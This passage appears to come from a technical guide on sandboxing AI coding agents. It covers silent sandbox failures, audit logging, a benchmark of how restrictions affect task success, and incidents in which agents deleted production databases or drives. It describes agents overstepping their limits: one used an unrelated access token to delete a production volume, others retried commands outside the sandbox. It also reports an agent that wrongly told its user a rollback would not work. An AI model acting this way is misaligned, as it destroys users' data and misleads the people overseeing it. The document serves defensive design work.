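Claude may also offer to retry the failed command outside the sandbox. Alice should decline, but she won't always be asked. A saved rule may approve the retry, the mode that bypasses permissions runs it without a prompt, and in auto mode a separate model decides whether to allow it. To keep a retry from spoiling the test, she can turn retries off first or add an "ask" rule for `Bash(dangerouslyDisableSandbox:true)`, which takes precedence over any matching allow rule.

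The probe runs only one of the 42 tests, which tries to create a forbidden file through a shell command. It would catch a sandbox that isn't running, probably the most serious fault, but not a missing rule for `.env` or a file tool with too much access.

### When enforcement fails silently

A sandbox can stop working while the agent keeps running. Commands then succeed more often, so alice has little reason to suspect a problem.

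A missing dependency is a common cause. To keep Claude Code from running commands unsandboxed when that happens, Anthropic gives administrators these settings:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

With the second setting, Claude Code exits at startup if the sandbox can't run. It therefore won't start on native Windows, which is inconvenient, but the failure is obvious.

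OpenShell offers a similar choice for Landlock. According to Nvidia, its `best_effort` mode logs a warning and continues without Landlock if the kernel doesn't support it. If the policy lists a path that OpenShell can't open, it skips that path and applies the other rules. Skipping a path usually makes the sandbox tighter, and may block some work, because Landlock rules only grant access. But if OpenShell can't open any of the paths, it runs without Landlock's limits. In `hard_requirement` mode, Nvidia says, any of these problems causes a failure, which is the better choice when nobody will read the warnings.

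A rule can also fail while the rest of the sandbox works. Claude Code can hide a secret inside a file by replacing whatever matches a pattern. If nothing matches, Claude Code on Linux skips the rule by default, so commands can read the real file. Anthropic recommends denying access to the whole file if the pattern might miss the secret. An entry in the list of forbidden hosts also blocks nothing if alice writes it as an IPv6 address that Claude Code can't parse. The command `claude doctor` warns about unreliable spellings in such lists.

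Some products reject a faulty policy. Mux, an app from the software company Coder for running coding agents, won't start if it can't read or validate the administrator's policy file, and it rejects fields it doesn't recognise. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, reports an error for unsupported policy keys instead of ignoring them. These checks catch misspelled settings, but they can miss a correctly spelled rule that names the wrong folder.

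Falling back to a weaker sandbox is harder to notice than having no sandbox at all. For example, Codex's unelevated sandbox on Windows would pass a write probe. Only a network test with a program that ignores proxy settings would reveal the fallback.

### What a log must record

A log that records only the account can't separate alice's deletions from those of an agent running as alice. These two entries contain enough detail to do so:

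| Field | Alice's deletion | The agent's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Account | alice | alice |
| Process ancestry | terminal → bash → rm | terminal → claude → bash → rm |
| Requested operation | delete `reports/june.pdf` | delete `reports/july.pdf` |
| Decision | allowed by file permissions | allowed by file permissions and the sandbox |
| Person's approval | not needed | none, because a saved rule matched |

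Process ancestry is the chain of programs that led to the action. The system has to record it when the action happens, because a parent process may exit before anyone investigates, and the operating system can later give its process ID to another process. If the agent asks a background service to delete the file, the chain leads to the service rather than to the agent, so the service has to log who sent the request.

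The approval field should show whether a person agreed to this particular action, a saved rule matched, or another model approved it. All three can happen in Claude Code. If the field contains only "approved", alice could appear to have accepted a deletion that she never saw.

Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for running agents in isolation, records many of these details. According to Docker's *Audit logs*, each policy decision produces a record of the request, who made it and the outcome, with fields that include the user, the target and the machine. Docker's *View and export audit events* explains that the online view has separate columns for the user and the agent, and that a decision can be to allow, deny or require consent. An entry that lists consent as required doesn't by itself show that anyone gave it.

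Each record also has a session number, but Docker's *Local audit logs* explains that this identifies one run of the background service that manages the sandboxes. The service may run all day while alice gives her agent several tasks, so the number doesn't always identify the task that led to a request. An identifier for each task would be more useful.

The records never include prompts, the agent's output or parameter values. This keeps private data and secrets out of the log, but an investigator who wants to know whether a web page led the agent to delete something also needs the agent's transcript.

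A log can be empty even when an agent has been active, because Docker produces records only for signed-in users who have a particular licence and whose organisation enforces a policy. The logs also leave out sandboxes that run in the cloud. On Linux, the local records are stored by default in the user's home directory, where a program running with alice's full rights could change them, so an organisation that relies on them should send copies elsewhere. Docker can store them online for 90 days.

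### What Boundary-Bench restricted

A policy can pass every test and still prevent the agent from doing its job. *Permission Denied* measures how often that happens. It uses Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as compiling a program, repairing a Git repository or setting up a web server. Twelve models attempted every task three times under each of three policies, making 9,612 runs.

| | Baseline | Ordinary user | Strict |
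|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Root | A separate user without `sudo` | The same, with `no_new_privs` and no Linux capabilities |
| Writing files | Anywhere | Wherever that user may write | The workspace, temporary folders and the harness's own folders |
| Reading files | Anywhere | Wherever that user may read | The same |
| Network | Open | Open | 205 approved domains and the model's own service |

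Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex, and xAI's Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. The other four models ran in a harness called Terminus-2. The agents learned of the limits only from error messages, so the study doesn't show how much listing the limits in the prompt would have helped.

The researchers measured how much the limits interfered with agents' work, not how well they would stop an attack. The strict policy doesn't narrow what the agent can read, and its approved domains include GitHub and cloud services to which a program could send data. Someone worried about leaked secrets would need tighter rules, and the results don't show how much those would interfere with the work. A high score under the strict policy means only that a model can still finish its work, not that it is safer.

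### Success and cost for twelve models

The costs below are for one pass through all 89 tasks, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Model | Success: baseline | Success: ordinary user | Success: strict | Cost: baseline | Cost: ordinary user | Cost: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | $46 | $50 | $59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | $25 | $29 | $30 |
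| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | $13 | $14 | $15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | $114 | $136 | $138 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | $123 | $147 | $164 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | $316 | $318 | $375 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | $215 | $213 | $290 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | $25 | $32 | $37 |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | $30 | $36 | $39 |
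| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | $20 | $30 | $27 |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | $19 | $35 | $26 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | $46 | $82 | $123 |
| Average | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% | $83 | $94 | $110 |

Removing root access lowered the success rate by 12.3 percentage points on average, and the strict policy's extra limits lowered it by only another 2. Average spending rose less when root access was removed ($11) than when the extra limits were added ($16). The strict policy adds limits on files, the network and privileges all at once, so the results can't separate their effects. The split between the two steps also depends on their order. If a task needs both root access and a blocked website, the whole loss already appears in the ordinary-user column.

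Few people run an agent as root on their own laptop. For alice, whose agent runs as an ordinary user, the fairer comparison is between the last two policies, ordinary user and strict. The strict policy lowered the success rate by 2 points and raised the cost by about 18%. Four models did slightly better under the strict policy, but with only three attempts per task, differences that small may be chance.

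The averages also hide large differences between models. Under the strict policy, Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points compared with the baseline, but its cost rose by 167%. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points while its cost rose by 21%. The harness matters as well. When the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Grok Build instead of Codex, it completed only 34.5% of tasks even without restrictions, a bigger drop than any policy caused. (Claude Fable 5's results are partly another model's, because Anthropic's safety system passed about 30% of its requests to Claude Opus 4.8.)

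About half of the average loss under the strict policy came from the tasks and their scoring. Seven tasks were impossible under that policy because six required writing to a protected system folder and one needed a file from a blocked website. In five others, the scoring program looked for the result only where an agent with root access would normally put it. In one of these, the agents had to build the database program SQLite. Many built it correctly in the workspace, but the original check gave all 36 attempts zero. A corrected check passed 80.6% of them.

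With the seven impossible tasks removed and the checks corrected, average success was 72.5% at baseline, 66.9% as an ordinary user and 65.1% under the strict policy. The strict policy therefore lowered success by 7.4 points rather than 14.3. Many of the standard solutions start by installing system software in the agents' containers, so the loss may be even smaller on a machine that already has the right tools.

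### How the agents responded to refusals

On the 82 tasks that remained possible, the agents rarely gave up, stopping early in 2.4% of baseline runs and 2.7% of runs under the strict policy. Timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs under the strict policy took 13% longer and used 26% more tokens than successful baseline runs of the same task by the same model.

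To see where the extra money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, both at baseline and under the strict policy. Success stayed at 84% on a task that involved compiling a verified C compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% on one that involved training an image classifier. The typical cost roughly tripled on both. In nearly every case, the agent hit a blocked path and then rebuilt its tools from source or looked for substitute data. A task that still succeeds can become much more expensive, and alice won't notice if she checks only whether the work is finished.

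Persistence is especially wasteful when a task is impossible. The strict policy made seven tasks impossible, and Grok 4.5's spending on them rose from about $1 at baseline to about $48. That increase accounts for around 60% of its extra spending under the policy. A spending limit for each task would have saved much of this money without affecting what the agent could achieve.

The study also counted refusals, and about one in three of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records met at least one. About a third of all transcripts were too long to store in full, so the count leaves out strict runs with incomplete records.

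| Limit | Runs with a refusal | Total refusals | Refusals per affected run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Network limits caused over 90% of the refusals, but they may not have done the most harm. About 62% of the network refusals were repeated attempts to reach a destination that the policy had already blocked, and package installers often retry automatically. In most tasks, an approved website also offered an equivalent file. Someone who only counts the refusals in a log could therefore relax the network rules when the agent's main problem is that it can't install a system package.

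The tasks that the strict policy would make harder were fairly easy to predict. Terminal-Bench includes a standard solution for each task, and for 50 tasks that solution still worked under the policy. On those, the agents' success rate hardly changed, falling from 73.8% to 71.8%. For another 32 tasks, the standard solution failed but the researchers found one that obeyed the policy. On those, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost was 2.6 times the baseline. Alice can do a similar check by running her usual build and test scripts under the new limits before she gives the agent any work. If they fail, she can install the missing package or add the missing folder to the policy once, so the agent doesn't spend time and money looking for a workaround.

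## Limiting harm from actions the permissions allow

Alice's agent is allowed to delete anything in `build/`, because the compiler can recreate it. The agent clears the folder while she is copying a finished program out of it for a customer. Every check passes, because the account has permission to delete the files, the path is inside the workspace and the command matches a saved rule. The deletion is wrong only because of its timing, which file permissions don't take into account.

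An access check tests whether an account may do something to an object, but not whether alice wants it done for the current task. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then to summarise the same issue. The agent should be able to write comments during the first task but not the second, even though both tasks use the same account and page.

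*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes two coding agents that issued commands to delete tables from live production databases during debugging. No harm resulted, because the tables were temporary ones that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild. But the controls did not distinguish temporary tables from critical ones.

Asking alice to approve each command doesn't fully solve this. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that approving an exact shell command doesn't establish which files it will delete or whether the user wanted each deletion.

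*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 207 reports of agents harming files, including some deliberate exploits. Writes account for 44% of the reports, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. The harm reached beyond the project in 42% of reports, and restricting the agent to its workspace would not prevent many of the others. Where the outcome is known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents, of which 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so neither collection shows how often agents cause harm.

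### Three losses

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent had rights over the production database while doing development work. A development account without those rights would have prevented the loss. Replit afterwards began separating development and production databases automatically.

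The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. After a loss, people should check the recovery options themselves instead of relying on the agent's answer.

The second loss happened on 27 November 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026). A photographer in Greece, identified as Tassos M, was using Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to write a program for sorting pictures. When the agent tried to clear the project's cache, its command named the whole D: drive instead of the project folder. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Tassos had chosen Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. The deletion bypassed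 the Recycle Bin, and Tassos couldn't recover the files, though most had copies on another drive. Google said it was investigating.

The agent used its user's ordinary right to delete files. A sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder would have saved the rest of the drive, though the agent could still have deleted the project.

The third loss occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor. While working in a test environment, the agent had a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send one request, which deleted the production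 database within nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, but customers whose bookings no longer existed were arriving to collect their cars. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway recovered the missing data by 27 April.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be limited. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says they could be limited to one project or environment, but admits that the steps for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. If Abdelwahab is right, a token limited to the test environment would have prevented the loss. A rule against reading the file that contained the token would also have prevented it.

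In all three cases, the agent had broader rights than its task needed, so the cases support least privilege but don't show what happens when the rights are already narrow. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) comes closer to showing this, because it compares broad and narrower grants on several database systems. The narrower grants protected existing data exactly where they withheld the operation that caused the loss. On Valkey, a fast data store, two of the tasks each had 21 trials with losses under the broad grant and none under the narrower one, which withheld the commands for emptying the database. A narrower grant of this kind doesn't help if a task requires deleting some rows and the agent deletes the wrong ones.

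Some systems also don't let administrators grant narrow permissions. In Cassandra, another database, any account permitted to modify data can also empty a table. The share of trials with permanent loss also varied by model, from 1.9% to 12.0%. The experiment used only about a dozen independent kinds of task per database, too few to be statistically confident of the improvement in any single database.

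### Why reading and network access need joint limits

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* mentions coding agents that pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. A coding agent may well need to read screenshots and to push to GitHub, but together these permissions let the agents publish private material.

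disclosure is possible ⇔ the agent can read a secret ∧ it can send data to someone who shouldn't have it

| | Network closed to commands | Network open |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the project only | Little can leak, beyond what the harness sends to the model's provider | The project's source code can leak |
| Reads the whole home directory | Secrets can reach the model's provider, but commands can't send them elsewhere | Any key or private file can leak |

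The operating system checks read permission when a program opens a file, and later checks only the destination when the program sends data over the network. Ordinary rules don't record that the outgoing data came from a private file, so whoever sets the limits has to consider file and network access together. Before alice allows a new host, she should check what the agent can read, and before she gives the agent access to a new folder, she should check which hosts it can reach.

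Limiting an agent to a short list of hosts doesn't stop it from sending data out if one of them accepts uploads, as GitHub does. When people run Claude Code in Anthropic's cloud, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the GitHub token. The proxy inspects each push, for example to check that the push goes to the configured branch, before attaching the token. Zhao's Aegis OS ties each secret to particular web addresses and kinds of request, so an agent allowed to comment on a project's issues can't use the same token to create a public page.

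Aegis OS also scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a key. Zhao acknowledges that the scan can miss encoded secrets and ordinary source code sent to an address the agent is allowed to write to. Denying the agent read access to anything that must not leave the machine is safer.

### Making a wrong action reversible

Since permissions can't reliably separate wanted deletions from unwanted ones, it helps to make deletions reversible.

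| Measure | What it helps with | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy, merged after review | Wrong edits and deletions in the project | The reviewer may miss something, and requests to other servers still take effect |
| Snapshots | Returning quickly to an earlier state | The agent may be able to delete them |
| Backups under another account | Loss of both the original and its snapshots | Work since the last backup is lost |
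| Delayed deletion | A deletion that someone notices in time | It may not cover overwritten data |
| A separate account for production | Test work that reaches live data | Some tasks need production access |

In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost both his data and its snapshots while using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes whole server setups from a written description. Claude had created duplicate resources because a file describing the existing setup was missing. After Grigorev supplied the file, Claude ran a command that destroyed everything listed in it, including the live site of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which kept the automation from correctly identifying what was safe to delete.

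According to the Tom's Hardware article *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the command also removed the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff restored 2.5 years of records within about a day. Grigorev has since added protection against deletion, and now reviews Terraform's plans and runs destructive steps by hand.

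A backup protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete or overwrite it. For `ledger`, an administrator could create an account, alice-backup, that can read the project and copies it every night to a folder the agent can't access. The backup account should fetch the files itself, so that the agent never needs write access to that folder. It should also keep several versions, because the next night's backup could overwrite a single copy with damaged files. With nightly backups, alice can lose up to a day's work.

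She also has to test that she can restore the files. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish television programme. The raw footage survived, but the backup system failed, so the editors had to start again. The broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor" and denied that AI was the cause, but a working backup would have saved months of work in either case.

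Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway used to keep volumes for 48 hours if they were deleted through its website, but it immediately erased those deleted through its programming interface, which the PocketOS agent used. Railway now applies the delay to both, and to the volumes' backups. But if an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until Monday morning, the data may be gone. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that people may also overlook deleted code, especially when error messages disappear along with it. A week would be a safer delay for data that people don't check every day. The agent's account also must not have permission to shorten the delay.

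Separate production accounts prevent some mistakes. With one, Replit's agent couldn't have deleted the live database, and a separate role could have protected the environment in the Kiro case. For work that does need production, Railway lets people collect several changes and review them before any takes effect. That step doesn't help if the agent can reach the same systems by a route that skips it, as the PocketOS agent did.

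### How Aegis OS copies and merges a project

Aegis OS applies the first two measures to local files. Suppose alice asks her agent to tidy up `ledger`:

1. Aegis OS makes a private copy of the project for the agent and records its starting state. The copy leaves out `.git` and bulky folders such as `node_modules`.
2. The agent edits files and runs tests in the copy, without approval prompts. It can save snapshots and return to them.
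3. When the agent asks to commit its work, Aegis OS compares the copy with the starting state and with alice's real folder.
4. If alice wants, Aegis OS runs a check, such as compiling the merged program, inside the sandbox.
5. Alice sees which files would change and approves or refuses.
6. Aegis OS writes all the approved changes to her folder, or none if there is a conflict.

This method is called copy-on-write because, on suitable disks, the two versions share storage until one of them changes. If the agent deleted `reports/` by mistake, the real folder would still be there, and alice could reject the deletion.

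The merge in step 3 matters because alice, or another agent, may edit the real files in the meantime. For each part of a file, let B be the starting version, H the version in alice's folder and A the agent's version:

- If H = B, Aegis OS takes A.
- If A = B, it keeps H.
- If both have changed in incompatible ways, it stops the whole commit.

Changes to different lines can still conflict. One agent might rename a function while another adds a call to its old name. In all ten trials of this kind, compiling the program before the commit caught the error.

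### What the tests of Aegis OS show

Zhao ran 80 attacks, ten in each of eight categories, against Aegis OS and against a sandbox that lets the agent change the real project directly. The numbers below show how many succeeded.

| Ten attacks of each kind | Direct sandbox, network open | Direct sandbox, network closed | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage the user's files | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Read credentials | 4 | 4 | 0 |
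| Send secrets to outside servers | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach another organisation's data | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Plant files that run later | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Misuse a secret on a permitted site | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Apply half of a conflicting change | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Overwrite someone else's edit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 68 | 48 | 0 |

Closing the network stopped 20 attacks, all of them attempts to misuse or send out secrets. The four credential reads still succeeded, but the commands had no way to send the credentials out.

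Zhao tested a direct sandbox modelled on the designs of Claude Code and Codex, not the products themselves. That sandbox allows changes to the project by design, so the first row reflects a difference in purpose more than a fault. Zhao wrote each attack category to test a particular protection. When Zhao switched the protections off one at a time, the matching attacks succeeded again. This shows that each protection works, but it shows little about attacks that nobody planned for. An earlier Linux version passed two categories only because a misconfigured mount hid the agent's workspace. A paired test of an action that should succeed, like those in alice's 42 tests, would have exposed the error.

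Copying takes little time. A project of 1,000 files took 6.3 milliseconds to copy on a Mac and 15.6 on Linux with btrfs, a file system that supports shared storage. On ext4, a common Linux file system that doesn't, it took 35.1 milliseconds and the copy used as much disk space as the original. Restoring 200 damaged files took under 9 milliseconds.

Zhao also used records of 52 real coding sessions, all from one organisation, to estimate the number of prompts:

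| When the system asks | Total prompts | Average per session |
|---|---|---|
| Before every change | 14,974 | 288 |
| Before each commit | 1,397 | 27 |
| With temporary approvals | 315 | 6 |

A temporary approval lets later commits through without a prompt for a limited time, such as an hour. Aegis OS still asks about files that can run automatically, like Git hooks, but a mistaken deletion of ordinary files could reach alice's real folder without her seeing it. She should therefore avoid temporary approvals for tasks that delete or reorganise files. Even without them, asking only before each commit removes about 91% of the prompts.

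The agent must also do its work through Aegis OS, because the copy does not protect the real folder if the agent's built-in shell can still change it. Discarding the copy also cannot undo a request to another server, so it would not have restored the PocketOS database.

### When to use a virtual machine

Most of the sandboxes described so far share a kernel with the user's other programs, so a fault in the kernel or the sandbox can let a program past its limits. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the software that runs it, called a hypervisor, separates the machine from the rest of the computer.

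Microsoft recommends microVMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted external code, and cites research that found language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. An ordinary sandbox is reasonable when alice's agent tests her own code with libraries she knows. If the agent has to build a stranger's repository, the stronger isolation of a microVM justifies the extra overhead.

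| Boundary | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Quick work on trusted code | It shares the computer's kernel |
| MicroVM | Untrusted code or sensitive data | More overhead than a process sandbox, and some products still lack a finished version |
| Full virtual machine | The same risks, when the work needs a complete operating system | More memory and slower starts, so fewer fit on one computer |
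| Cloud PC | Company agents that should stay off employees' machines | The company has to manage it, and the agent needs remote access to its files |

As with Windows Sandbox, alice has to reinstall her tools in a virtual machine and decide how to move the project in and out. Copying it in and reviewing the changes afterwards protects her original files. Sharing the real folder with write access is easier, but the agent can then delete it as before.

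Aegis OS has an interface for microVMs, but Zhao has not yet connected it to working ones. Microsoft's microVMs are still experimental, so people who need this protection on Windows today will probably have to use a full virtual machine or a cloud PC.

A virtual machine limits an agent's access to the host computer, but doesn't narrow the rights of any credentials inside the virtual machine. An agent in a virtual machine could have deleted the same database if it had Crane's token and a connection to Railway.
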